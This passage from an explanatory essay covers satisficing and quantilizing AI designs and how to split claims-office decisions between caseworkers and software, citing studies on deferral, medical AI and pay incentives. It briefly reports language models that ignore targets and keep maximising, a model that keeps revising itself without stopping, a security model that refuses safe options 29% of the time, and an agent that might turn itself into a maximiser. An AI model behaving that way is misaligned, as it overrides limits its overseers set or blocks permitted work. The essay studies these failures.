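The same cap partly answers Armstrong's objection. Handing the task to a maximiser is itself an action, so the cap applies to it. If a competent person would do it once in 1,000 times, a quantilizer with q at 5% will do it at most once in 50. MIRI notes that maximising, though it may be a good way to satisfice, is not necessarily a good way to quantilize.

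### Where the guarantee runs out

The guarantee is relative to the trusted distribution, so it offers little protection if that distribution is poor. If one in 20 trusted letters were harmful, the highest-scoring 5% could all be harmful.

Repeated choices also weaken the quantilizer's limit on harm. A program that picks a new letter every day, with a 1-in-50 chance of harm each time, has a 64% chance of sending at least one harmful letter in 50 days. The limit weakens further when harm depends on a combination of choices. If harm takes two rare actions in a row, each with a probability of 1 in 1,000, the trusted distribution produces the pair once in a million times. The quantilizer can produce it once in 2,500, because it can make each action 20 times as likely.

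The program could rank whole 50-day plans instead of single letters, which brings the factor back to 20. However, good and bad letters largely cancel out within a plan. If each letter in a plan is a random draft, the best 5% of plans average about 58 points per letter, compared with 97.5 when the program quantilizes each day separately. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of choices, assuming their costs are independent, and gives a polynomial-time algorithm.

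A quantilizer is also of little use when a task calls for something unusual, because the cap that limits the chance of rare disasters also limits the chance of rare successes. If one trusted letter in a million has a brilliant new layout, the program will choose it at most once in 50,000 times.

The hidden effects must also be harms, with no large hidden benefits to offset them. Suppose half of the trusted letters do 100 points of hidden harm and the other half do 100 points of hidden good. The average is zero, so the distribution looks harmless, but the top 5% by score might all come from the harmful half. Carey proves that if hidden effects are unlimited in both directions, only copying the trusted distribution has any guarantee. If hidden harm is limited but hidden benefit is not, either copying or maximising has a better guarantee than anything in between.

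Carey also tested quantilizers on three simple games in which the score differed from the real aim. In the first, the aim was to drive a car out of a valley, but the score rewarded being far to the right, so a maximising program parked on the right-hand hill. In the second, the score rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, and the maximiser made it fall over. The third was a pinball game where a player can trap the ball between two bumpers and collect points indefinitely. Carey used recordings of people playing as the trusted distribution.

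The quantilizers beat the maximiser on the real aim in all three games. In the hopping game, the version that learned from the top 1% of recordings also did much better than a program that simply imitated the human players, but in the other two games the quantilizers did slightly worse than imitation. Pinball was one of those two and the only game where the theory offered a guarantee, so the results did not match the theory well. One possible reason is that a small q leaves few examples to learn from. In pinball, 1% of the 380 recordings is about four games.

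### Aiming for a range

A threshold has no upper limit, and a quantilizer still favors higher scores. Jobst Heitzig, of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, works on programs that aim for a range of acceptable results instead. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024), which he co-wrote, describes a version for several measures at once. The user states which combinations of expected totals are acceptable, such as ten oranges or apples in any mix for no more than €1 each. The program never combines the measures into a single score.

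With a single measure, the method works as follows:

1. Calculate the lowest and highest expected totals that the program could reach from each situation.
2. Choose a preferred action by any criterion, such as caution.
3. If that action would lead to a total outside the acceptable range, choose a second action that errs in the other direction.
4. Pick between the two at random, with probabilities that bring the expected total into the range and make the preferred action as likely as possible.
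5. Give the chosen action its own target, and repeat from the new situation.

Suppose a program in the claims office has to send an average of 300 claims a day for checking. It can send at most 280 under its preferred setting and at least 320 under the alternative, so it can average 300 by using each on half the days. If the manager accepts any average from 290 to 300, the program can use its preferred setting on up to three-quarters of the days, because 0.75 × 280 + 0.25 × 320 = 290. A wider range gives the program more freedom to choose actions for other reasons, including safety.

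The target applies to the average, so the process would meet it while regularly missing the office's standard. On the days when the program sends 320 claims, the caseworkers would need 1,920 minutes and have only 1,800. Dima and colleagues suggest favouring actions that reduce the variation in results, but their guarantee does not cover that variation.

An upper limit removes the simplest version of Armstrong's shortcut, because a program that converted itself into a maximiser would overshoot it. The limit may also keep out suspicious results. If every letter had to score between 80 and 90, the bad draft that scored 100 would fail. But if only the average had to be in that range, the program could send the bad letter and offset it with low-scoring ones.

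Dima and colleagues propose several safety criteria for choosing among the actions that would meet the goal. One measures how unpredictable the program could make its surroundings if it malfunctioned, and another measures how far it departs from a default way of doing the task. They suggest using the criteria to make some actions more likely than others, but advise against maximising or minimising any of them, since that would bring back the original problem.

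The method takes fairly little computation. The amount needed to prepare it grows in proportion to the number of possible transitions between situations, and the amount needed at each step grows polynomially with the number of measures. But the guarantee holds only in the program's model of the world, which must be finite, have known probabilities and never return to an earlier situation. If none of the measures reflects whether claimants know their right to appeal, the program can satisfy all of them with the bad letter.

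### Minimum standards inside a language model

*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (Chehade and colleagues, 2025) applies a threshold to text as a language model writes it. The method, SITAlign, maximises one quality of the text and requires only a minimum of another. To find a suitable minimum, Chehade and colleagues first had a model write 20 responses to each of a set of prompts, then scored the responses for harmlessness on a scale from −36 to 0. GPT-4 judged over 90% of those that scored at least −12 to be harmless, so raising the score further seemed to gain little.

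A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, SITAlign takes ten candidate tokens and estimates how helpful and how harmless the finished response would be with each one. It then raises the probability of the candidates with higher estimated helpfulness. Harmlessness affects the choice only as much as needed to keep its expected score above the minimum, and a further term keeps the text close to what the original model would write.

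The tests compared SITAlign with a method that maximises a weighted sum of the two qualities. With GPT-4 as the judge, SITAlign improved the win-or-tie rate on helpfulness by 22.3% while meeting its harmlessness threshold. In a test that combined helpfulness with humour, the improvement was about 10%. A third test, on the quality and faithfulness of summaries, also favoured SITAlign. The weighted-sum method scored higher on the secondary quality each time, as expected, because SITAlign only has to reach a minimum on it. Raising the harmlessness threshold made responses less helpful and, above a certain level, hardly any more harmless.

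SITAlign satisfices on one quality and maximises the other, helpfulness, so a response can still score highly because of flaws in the helpfulness score. Chehade and colleagues leave open whether thresholds reduce this problem. The minimum applies to an estimated average, so individual responses can fall below it, and GPT-4 judged up to one in ten of the responses above it to be harmful. GPT-4 also helped set the threshold, which makes the test less independent than one with human judges.

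### A model that can refuse every option

The small model that Hegelich and colleagues built on Selten's theory can reject every option it receives. It decides in about 30 milliseconds whether, for example, a program may run a command on a company's computers. One of their test cases offers a choice between wiping a live database to free disk space and cracking the system's passwords, so a model that has to pick one will do something destructive.

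Four versions of the model, all with the same underlying network, took a set of 352 security tests:

- A version that had to choose one of the options never refused, even when all of them were destructive.
- With "none of these" as an extra option, it refused all 80 sets of destructive commands in one group of tests. But its decisions never changed when the organisation's priorities did.
- With the priorities written into its instructions as well, it got 78% of all the tests right.
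- The version with Selten's procedure and fixed minimums got 83% right.

The largest gain from Selten's procedure came when priorities changed. The full version handled 47 of 48 such pairs of cases correctly, while the version with written priorities handled about 35. But on a separate set of 200 cases, the version with written priorities scored 85.5% and the full version 81.5%. The full version was also overcautious. In one group of tests, it refused every option 29% of the time even though a safe one was available.

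An office could get much of the benefit just by adding a "none of these" option and stating its priorities. The full version also gives a clear reason for each refusal, because a reviewer can see which goal fell below its minimum. The goal scores are still the model's estimates, so the model can approve a harmful command if it scores the command too highly.

### Do language models stop when they have enough?

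Designers often tell a language model what target to reach and rely on it to stop there. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested this with long tasks in which a model had to keep a quantity near a target or balance several goals. In a summary of the work, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta report that models in various scenarios ignored the target and kept increasing the quantity without limit. They argue that the models were not simply losing track of the conversation, because the failures consistently resembled a maximiser's behaviour.

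Models also differ in when they stop working on a task. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026), six models repeatedly revised their own instructions and chose when to stop. Each did nine runs with the same tools and starting conditions. Anthropic's two models stopped in every run, usually early. GPT-4o almost never stopped, and one of its runs reached version 101. An office that replaces one model with another may therefore change its stopping rule without meaning to.

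*Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) examines agents that keep consulting a source after judging its answers useless. Telling one model it was allowed to give up made it stop earlier, but not in response to the evidence. Smaller models that knew they had a limit of eight or 16 actions tended to answer when they reached it. When the researchers enforced a stopping rule from outside, the agents answered at the same point under both limits. Several models succeeded as often with the deadline alone as with the enforced rule, so a good success rate does not show that an agent stops for the right reason. A designer who wants a search to end when the evidence runs out should put the rule in ordinary code.

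Sometimes the right decision is not to act. *AgentAbstain* (2026) gave 17 models pairs of similar tasks, one to carry out and one to decline. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had a paired accuracy of 59.5%, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored slightly lower. On average, accuracy was 21 percentage points higher on the tasks that called for action. Models that were better at completing tasks were not meaningfully better at recognising when to decline.

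Even a program that does stop at its target needs one that it can reach. Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026), in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, analyse a rule for choosing repeatedly among options with unknown success rates. The value of each option is

share of past trials × (observed success rate − aspiration level)

and the program picks the option with the highest value. Suppose claimants understand one letter 60% of the time and another 50%. With an aspiration level of 55%, the program settles on the better letter once it has tried both enough. With a level of 80%, both values are negative, and the program keeps returning to whichever letter it has neglected. The values balance when it sends the better letter 60% of the time and the worse one 40%, and it never settles. In simulations by Shinriki and colleagues, adjusting the level in the light of results reduced the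 loss from choosing inferior options.

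## Dividing the cases between people and software

Even software with a well-chosen goal gets some claims wrong, so the manager of the claims office has to decide which claims it should settle without a caseworker. People and software can share a set of cases in four main ways:

- The software decides every case.
- The software advises on every case and a person decides.
- The software decides the cases where its confidence is high and hands the others to a person. This is deferral, a form of what hospitals call triage.
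- A person and the software decide separately, and a second person settles any disagreement.

Software that decides every claim makes 50 mistakes a day. The result of advice is harder to predict because it depends on how people use it. Let c be the share of the software's mistakes that caseworkers correct, and w the share of its right answers that they wrongly overturn. Then

mistakes = 50 × (1 − c) + 950 × w

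If caseworkers correct 60% of the mistakes and wrongly overturn 2% of the right answers, the total is 20 + 19 = 39 mistakes, just within the office's limit of 40. If they wrongly overturn 3%, the total rises to 48.5, and reviewing every claim has achieved almost nothing. Right answers outnumber wrong ones by 19 to one, so overturning even a small share of them adds many mistakes. The manager doesn't know c or w, so can't tell whether this design would meet the standard.

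### The deferral rule

A case should go to a person when

person's expected loss + cost of the person's effort < software's expected loss

The expected loss is the probability of a mistake multiplied by what the mistake costs. If all mistakes cost the same amount L, and a check costs k, the rule becomes

software's chance of error − person's chance of error > k / L

The earlier calculation used this rule with L set to $100, which gave a value of up to $5.33 for a full check of one of the 300 least certain claims. On the other 700 claims, caseworkers would do worse than the software even if their time were free.

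To use the rule, the manager has to estimate how often the software and the person would each be wrong on each kind of case, the cost of a check, and the cost of each kind of mistake. The person's error rate is easy to misjudge, because claims that confuse software may also confuse people. The example assumes that the office's caseworkers are right on 92% of any group of claims, but real caseworkers might be right on only 88% of the 300 least certain ones. They would then make 36 mistakes on those claims, bringing the office's total to 46. To meet the standard, they need to be right on at least 90% of those 300. A manager can measure their accuracy by having caseworkers decide a sample of uncertain claims without seeing the software's answers, then investigating each claim thoroughly to find the right answer.

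An office with a fixed number of staff can divide claims between caseworkers and software without putting a value on mistakes. It ranks the claims by how much more likely the software is to be wrong than a caseworker, and gives caseworkers the claims with the largest difference first. It stops when the caseworkers run out of time or when the software is no more likely than a caseworker to be wrong on the remaining claims.

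### Three designs for the claims office

The manager tries three designs in turn.

| Design | Caseworkers' mistakes | Software's mistakes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software decides everything | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Caseworkers decide 300 claims picked at random | 24 | 35 | 59 |
| Caseworkers decide the 300 least certain claims | 24 | 10 | 34 |

Giving caseworkers 300 claims picked at random leads to more mistakes than leaving every claim to the software, because the caseworkers' error rate on those claims is 8% and the software's is 5%. Giving them the 300 claims the software is least certain about takes the same 1,800 minutes of their time and removes 25 of the 59 mistakes. This design meets the whole standard, so the search ends there.

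### If the confidence scores are wrong

This design works only if most of the software's mistakes are among the claims with the lowest confidence scores. If the 300 lowest-scoring claims contain e of the 50 mistakes, the office's total number of mistakes is 24 + (50 − e), or 74 − e.

| Mistakes among the 300 lowest-scoring claims | Total mistakes |
|---|---|
| 40 | 34 |
| 34 | 40 |
| 30 | 44 |
| 24 | 50 |
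| 15 (no better than chance) | 59 |

The office meets its standard only if at least 34 of the software's 50 mistakes are in the group. If fewer than 24 are, the office would do better to let the software decide every case.

Scores can also put the claims in the right order but be badly calibrated. If scores are calibrated, the software is right on 95% of the claims it scores at 95%. Calibration doesn't matter while the office always gives caseworkers the 300 claims with the lowest scores, but it does if the office uses a cut-off. Suppose caseworkers decide every claim with a score below 92%, which is their own accuracy. With calibrated scores, they get the same 300 claims. If the scores are too high, they might get only 100 of them, on which the software would have made about 13 mistakes. The office would then make about 45 mistakes in total, while its caseworkers sat idle for two-thirds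 of the day. If the scores are too low and 600 claims fall below the cut-off, checking them would take 3,600 minutes and half would have to wait.

A designer with enough past cases can correct the calibration. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, did this for GPT-4o's judgements of whether statements were true. They sorted the model's raw scores into 200 bands and replaced each score with the share of statements in its band that were true. This gives the office a sensible cut-off, but it does little for scores that misrank the claims. If the 300 lowest-scoring claims contain only 30 mistakes, relabelling the scores still leaves the office with 44.

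### Two opinions and a tiebreaker

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, study the arrangement in which a person and the software decide separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person decides. Let h be the probability that a person is right and m the probability that the software is. If all their errors are independent, then

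accuracy = hm + h²(1 − m) + h(1 − h)m

The three terms cover the cases where both are right, where only the first person is right and the second person agrees, and where only the software is right and the second person sides with it. The average number of human decisions per case is

2 − [hm + (1 − h)(1 − m)]

For the whole claims office, h is 0.92 and m is 0.95, which gives an accuracy of 98.6%, or 14 mistakes a day. But the office would need 1,122 full checks a day, the work of nearly 19 caseworkers. A majority vote among three caseworkers, with the third deciding only when the first two disagree, would leave 18 mistakes a day and need about 36 caseworkers.

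The manager could use the tree on the uncertain claims only. Caseworkers and software would disagree on about 19% of them, so there would be time to handle 251 claims this way and leave the other 49 to the software. The office would then make about 23 mistakes, compared with 34 under the design it chose. This would also have met the limit of 30, which the manager gave up after comparing only designs with a single decision-maker for each claim. A satisficer who stops at the first design that passes can miss an improvement of this size.

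The total of 23 depends on the second caseworker's errors being independent of the first's. If the second always repeated the first's answer, the total would be 37, which is worse than simple deferral because the second opinions would take time without changing any answers.

Berger and colleagues tested the tree on six existing data sets covering skin cancer, deepfake videos, geopolitical forecasts and criminal rearrests. It beat a three-person majority vote in all six, by 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points, and used 28% to 44% fewer human decisions. But the software alone beat the tree in all six. According to their model, the tree beats both the software and the majority vote only when people and software are about equally accurate and make different enough mistakes.

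A designer can also adjust which mistakes the tree produces by changing the software's cut-off. At one extreme, the software always returns "grant", and the office refuses a claim only when two caseworkers would both refuse it. This suits an office that considers wrongful refusals much worse than overpayments.

Larger groups can also benefit when their members make different mistakes. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study in which groups of several people and several AI systems were the most reliable, because one side often got right what the other got wrong. The study used written case descriptions, not patients.

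### When people have the last word

Most experiments have tested advice. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, each of which measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They expressed the differences in standard deviations, using Hedges' g. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

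| People and AI together, compared with | Hedges' g |
|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 |
| The better of the two alone, all results | −0.23 |
| The better of the two, where people were better | +0.46 |
| The better of the two, where AI was better | −0.54 |
| The better of the two, in decision tasks | −0.27 |
| The better of the two, in creative tasks | +0.19 (could be chance) |

In the analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, people did better with AI than alone, but on average the pair did worse than the better of the two working alone. One set of experiments used the same design and equally accurate AI for different tasks. When identifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust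 the software. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference on average.

In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments divided the subtasks between people and AI in advance. Their average gain was 0.22, but with so few experiments this could easily be due to chance. The meta-analysis therefore provides strong evidence about advice but very weak evidence about deferral.

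The advice may also have been tested unfairly. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the analysis and found that only ten included conditions in which participants learned the right answers as they went along. When people received explanations without this feedback, the human–AI pair did worse than the better of the two alone (−0.31). When people received both, the pair tended to do better (+0.30), although that estimate is uncertain. No experiment had varied the feedback, so other differences between the studies could explain the pattern.

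Medical studies show a similar split. A meta-analysis by Liu and others of 52 clinical studies, summarised in *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, found that AI generally helped clinicians, but that teams of the two outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected. Clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one passed the case to the other. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* reviewed 140 studies and found that most of them reported benefits from teaming people with AI. But the studies defined effectiveness inconsistently and usually measured short-term task performance rather than patient outcomes.

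### When to automate and when to advise

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky tested deferral directly. Their method needs a calibrated probability x that a statement is true. Software that acts alone is right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. Let V(x) be the probability that a person who sees x gets the answer right. The software should decide whenever

max(x, 1 − x) > V(x)

and a person should decide otherwise. The designer can estimate V from cases in which people have already seen the software's probability, without testing every possible design. The main assumption is that people's accuracy depends only on x, however the software presents it and whichever other cases they receive.

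In the first stage, 1,501 Americans each judged whether 30 statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. For each statement, they saw GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that it was true and a link to a Google search. When the estimate was 50%, participants were right 62% of the time, while GPT-4o could only have guessed. When the estimate was below 33% or above 69%, participants would have done better by following it. The researchers attribute this shortfall mainly to participants' overconfidence in what they had found out for themselves. In the second stage, new participants worked under five designs.

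| Design | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Software decides confident cases; people see its probability on the rest | 74.9% |
| Software decides confident cases; people decide the rest without advice | 74.7% |
| Software decides everything (calculated) | 73.3% |
| People decide everything, with one of three levels of advice | 72.5% |
| People decide everything, with the exact probability | 72.3% |
| People decide everything, without advice | 68.9% |

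The first-stage estimates predicted all five results to within 1.6 percentage points. If people have to make every decision, advice is clearly worth giving, and a simple three-level signal works as well as an exact figure. Once the software decides the cases it is confident about, the remaining probabilities are close to 50% and give people little information. Advice on those cases adds only 0.2 points, which could be chance.

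This supports the claims office's design, in which caseworkers decide the uncertain claims without seeing the software's answers. But the participants were amateurs judging trivia, and trained caseworkers may use advice differently. An office has reason to test this on its own staff, since the clinical finding favoured considering both assessments together.

### Sorting mammograms by risk

The best evidence from ordinary practice comes from breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to this double reading or to reading with AI. The software scored each examination's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that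 scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and the software also marked suspicious areas on higher-risk examinations.

The main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a screening that missed them and before the next one is due. The non-inferiority margin was 20%, so AI-supported reading would pass if the data ruled out a rate more than 1.2 times that of the other group. The rates were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. AI-supported reading passed narrowly, but the trial did not establish that it reduces interval cancers.

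Other measures favoured AI more clearly. Screening found 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without, with the same rate of false alarms in both groups. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of such studies, reports that screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the group without AI, with 44.2% less screen reading in the AI group.

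The researchers had also set an aspiration level for safety. According to Healthcare in Europe, the lowest acceptable detection rate was three cancers per 1,000 women, compared with five in the existing programme. This was undemanding, because detection could have fallen by almost 40% without missing it.

The software in this trial determined how many radiologists read each case but never decided a case alone, so the trial cannot show whether the radiologists improved on the software. Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, tested software alone. According to the review, one radiologist with AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, and AI alone found 2% fewer, a small enough difference for AI alone to count as non-inferior.

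The same software can give different results depending on how a clinic divides the work. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* compared several arrangements, some of them simulated. One form of triage would cut reading by 44% but miss one cancer that routine double reading found. Another would cut reading by 37%, miss none of those cancers and recall 12.2% fewer women for further tests. Using AI as an additional reader found more cancers but increased the workload by 6%. A clinic short of radiologists could reasonably choose a different arrangement from one that cannot accept any extra missed cancers.

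Having radiologists read fewer scans does not always free much of their time. A Norwegian study, *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, found that halving the reading of screening mammograms would have only a low to moderate effect on radiologists' total workload. Each reading takes 30 to 60 seconds, and radiologists have many other duties.

### Who plans and who executes

People and software can also divide the steps within one task. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that decision tasks might go better if AI did only the parts at which it clearly outperforms people. Programmers already work in a somewhat similar way with AI agents. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, from October 2025 to April 2026. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions,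 such as what to build and what counted as finished, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and what code to write.

The agent took about ten actions per instruction on average. It took about eight when people kept more than 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when they left more than 80% of the planning to it.

Sessions with novices in the subject ended in verified success, with hard evidence such as passing tests, 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for people with at least intermediate knowledge. Lawyers, managers and others outside software did nearly as well as programmers, which suggests that understanding the problem matters more than being able to write the code.

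Anthropic, which sells the tool, used a language model to read the sessions and judge who made each decision. It could not see whether anyone later used the results. The figures describe how people divide the work, but there is no comparison with other divisions to show whether this one is best.

### Do people make better software worse?

If software keeps improving, people who have the last word over its decisions may start to make the results worse. Ezekiel Emanuel, a bioethicist and former White House health adviser, and three co-authors argued this about medicine in *JAMA* in August 2026. Their essay, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, rejects the usual view that doctors assisted by AI will provide the best care.

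Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) sets out the evidence from Emanuel and colleagues. In one comparison, OpenAI's o3 model listed the right diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while physicians did so in 15.9% of a subset of 302. The essay also cites the 2024 meta-analysis, in which adding a person made results worse wherever AI alone did better than people alone, and the review of 52 clinical studies, which found that doctors with AI did no better than AI alone. Emanuel and colleagues blame people's tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when they know it is more accurate, and the loss of skill among doctors who rely on software. They compare medicine to chess, where by 2017 computers alone had overtaken the best teams of people and computers. They expect AI to be ready to work alone in some medical workflows, perhaps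 many, by 2030.

Two of the co-authors have a financial interest in that future. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an AI company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI.

John Whyte, the head of the American Medical Association, answered in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) that physicians have to stay in the loop, and doubted that anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them. He may be right about what patients want, but that doesn't answer a claim about accuracy. The physician Sumant Ranji gives a more relevant reply in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, where he argues that medicine's long experience of trying to improve the quality of care is a reason for caution. The essay itself concedes that most of its evidence comes from simulated cases. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) accepts that AI alone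 can outperform people using the same AI on hard reasoning tasks, but adds that such tests do not capture the breadth of clinical practice.

There is also less evidence on whether doctors lower AI's results with recent systems. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomised simulation, found no significant difference between physicians with AI and AI alone, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a sizeable difference in either direction.

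The essay's argument has a gap because it moves from advice to autonomy without considering deferral. The claims office's software is more accurate overall than its caseworkers, 95% to 92%, yet handing the right 300 claims to the caseworkers reduces the office's mistakes from 50 to 34. Average accuracy is therefore not enough to decide whether people should take part. They help if they do better than the software on some cases and the office can identify those cases.

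As software improves, there are fewer cases that people decide more accurately. Suppose a new version makes only 20 mistakes a day, 16 of them among its 300 least certain claims. Its error rate on those claims is 5.3%, compared with 8% for caseworkers, so handing them all to caseworkers would raise the office's total from 20 mistakes to 28. But if the 50 least certain claims contained ten of the mistakes, handing over just those would reduce the total to 14.

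Agarwal and colleagues estimated how far this has gone in fact-checking by combining their measurements of people with the scores of GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026. Working alone with web access, the model judged 86.4% of statements correctly. If people made every decision with its advice, accuracy would fall to 83.0%, which supports the essay's warning. Under the best division of cases, people would still decide 13.9% of the statements, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, but they would improve accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points. The forecast assumes that people would respond to the new model's probabilities as they did to the old one's. The model's true accuracy is probably higher, because 12 of the 20 apparent errors the researchers examined came from wrong or ambiguous answers in the database.

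## Getting a person to check a recommendation when checking pays

The claims office cuts its mistakes to 34 a day only if caseworkers decide the 300 least certain claims themselves. Suppose the screen shows them the software's recommendation, with a button to accept it. A full check takes six minutes, and pressing the button takes a second. The office may have made it better for caseworkers to press the button than to check, so those who press it on most claims aren't necessarily lazy or badly informed.

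### When a sensible person accepts

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, extend an earlier model of a person who faces one recommendation and can either accept it or work out an answer independently. The model has five quantities:

- P_AI is the probability that the software is right.
- P_H is the probability that the person is right after working out the answer.
- γ is the reward for a right decision.
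- β is the penalty for a wrong one.
- λ is the effort of working out the answer, in the same units as the reward.

A person who accepts can expect

P_AI × γ − (1 − P_AI) × β

and a person who works out the answer can expect

P_H × γ − (1 − P_H) × β − λ

The effort comes off whether or not the answer turns out to be right. Someone who wants the larger amount will accept when the first is at least as large as the second. Adding β to both and dividing by γ + β gives the acceptance condition:

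P_AI ≥ P_H − λ / (γ + β)

A person gains γ + β by being right instead of wrong, because they collect the reward and avoid the penalty.

The office's software is right on 260 of the 300 least certain claims, or 87%, and a caseworker who checks them is right on 92%. Suppose the caseworker gains 1 point for a right decision, loses 1 point for a wrong one, and spends 0.2 points of effort on a full check. The threshold for accepting without checking is then 0.92 − 0.2/2 = 0.82. The software is above it, so the caseworker accepts its recommendations and averages 0.73 points per claim, compared with 0.64 for checking. If all five caseworkers reason this way, nobody corrects the software's 40 mistakes on these claims. With the ten among the other 700 claims, the office makes 50 mistakes a day, as many as the software would make without caseworkers.

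These caseworkers know exactly how accurate they and the software are, so more training or a clearer display of the software's confidence would not change their minds. Their rule has the same form as the office's rule for deferral. The difference in error rates is 5.3 percentage points, which is less than the caseworker's effort divided by the stakes (10 points), so the check isn't worth making for the caseworker. The office has already paid for the 1,800 minutes and has no better use for them, so it gives up almost nothing by having the caseworkers check.

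Holstein and colleagues call it over-reliance whenever a person accepts advice but would have been more accurate alone. That definition is too strict if the person's effort has another use. A caseworker who could spend the six minutes on something more valuable to claimants would be right to accept the advice, even if that led to a few more mistakes.

### Changing the caseworker's calculation

The office can make checking worthwhile by raising the stakes, by making the check easier, or by paying a bonus, θ, for each right decision that a caseworker reaches independently. With the bonus, the condition for accepting becomes

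P_AI ≥ P_H + (θ × P_H − λ) / (γ + β)

The table gives the change that would tip the balance if the office altered one quantity and left the others alone.

| Quantity | Now | Checking wins when it is |
|---|---|---|
| Stakes, γ + β | 2 | above 3.75 |
| Effort, λ | 0.2 | below 0.107 |
| Bonus, θ | 0 | above 0.101 |

If effort is proportional to time, the second row means cutting a check from 6 minutes to 3.2 without any loss of accuracy.

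A bonus just above 0.101 is enough to make checking worthwhile on claims where the software is right 87% of the time. Holstein and colleagues recommend a bonus of λ/P_H, which is 0.2/0.92 = 0.217 here. Caseworkers collect it only when they are right, so they earn an average of 0.92 × 0.217 = 0.2 points per check, which exactly offsets the effort of checking. The threshold for accepting a recommendation then rises to 0.92, so on every kind of claim, caseworkers accept whenever the software is at least as accurate as they are.

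A larger bonus can lead to more mistakes. If the office paid more than 0.36 on every claim, caseworkers would also gain by checking the other 700 claims, where the software is right 98.6% of the time. But they have time for only 300 checks. If they moved 100 of these from the uncertain claims to the others, the office would make about 46 mistakes a day instead of 34.

The office also can't pay for right decisions until it knows which ones were right, and it may not find out until an appeal or an investigation. If it investigates one decision in ten, it would have to pay 2.17 points for each confirmed right answer to keep the average incentive the same. Holstein and colleagues add that effort and accuracy are hard to observe and differ from person to person, and that fixed salaries leave less room for such payments.

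### An experiment with three ways of paying

Holstein and colleagues tested the idea on 180 people, who had five minutes to name the objects in up to 30 distorted photographs. For each one they saw the software's answer and its confidence, in four bands from very low to very high. They could accept the answer or go to a second screen, where the software's answer no longer appeared, and choose among 16 categories. A third of the participants worked under each scheme:

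- Plain pay gave £0.06 for every right answer.
- The flat bonus gave £0.03 for a right answer and another £0.03 if the participant had chosen to solve the photograph independently.
- The targeted bonus gave £0.03 for a right answer and another £0.06 for solving it independently, but only where the software's confidence was low.

All three had the same maximum of £1.80. The photographs included ten that people and software identified about equally well, ten on which the software did better and ten on which people did better.

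| | Plain pay | Flat bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right answers** | | | |
| People and software equally good | 61.3% | 60.1% | 59.9% |
| Software better | 81.4% | 84.1% | 87.1% |
| People better | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| **Participant accepted the software's answer** | | | |
| People and software equally good | 48.5% | 17.7% | 32.4% |
| Software better | 73.4% | 29.7% | 52.3% |
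| People better | 22.1% | 15.4% | 13.1% |

The targeted bonus raised accuracy by more than seven percentage points on the photographs where people had the advantage, which is where a manager would want the extra effort. The flat bonus reduced acceptance the most overall but slightly lowered accuracy on those photographs. Accuracy across all photographs differed little, at 64.3% under plain pay, 63.2% under the flat bonus and 65.3% under the targeted bonus.

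Many participants also gamed the flat bonus by choosing to solve a photograph and then entering the answer the software had just shown them. Holstein and colleagues recorded this pattern at rates of 45% under the flat bonus, 32% under the targeted bonus and 17% under plain pay. A matching answer doesn't prove copying, since two correct answers always match, but several participants wrote that they copied for the money.

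Participants also found the targeted bonus more mentally demanding and finished fewer photographs with it, an average of 23.6, compared with 25.4 under plain pay and 26.9 under the flat bonus. Multiplying these figures by the accuracy rates gives roughly 15 right answers per person with the targeted bonus, 16 with plain pay and 17 with the flat bonus. The claims office would benefit from a targeted bonus only if its caseworkers could still finish their 300 checks on time.

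### Rejecting advice that is right

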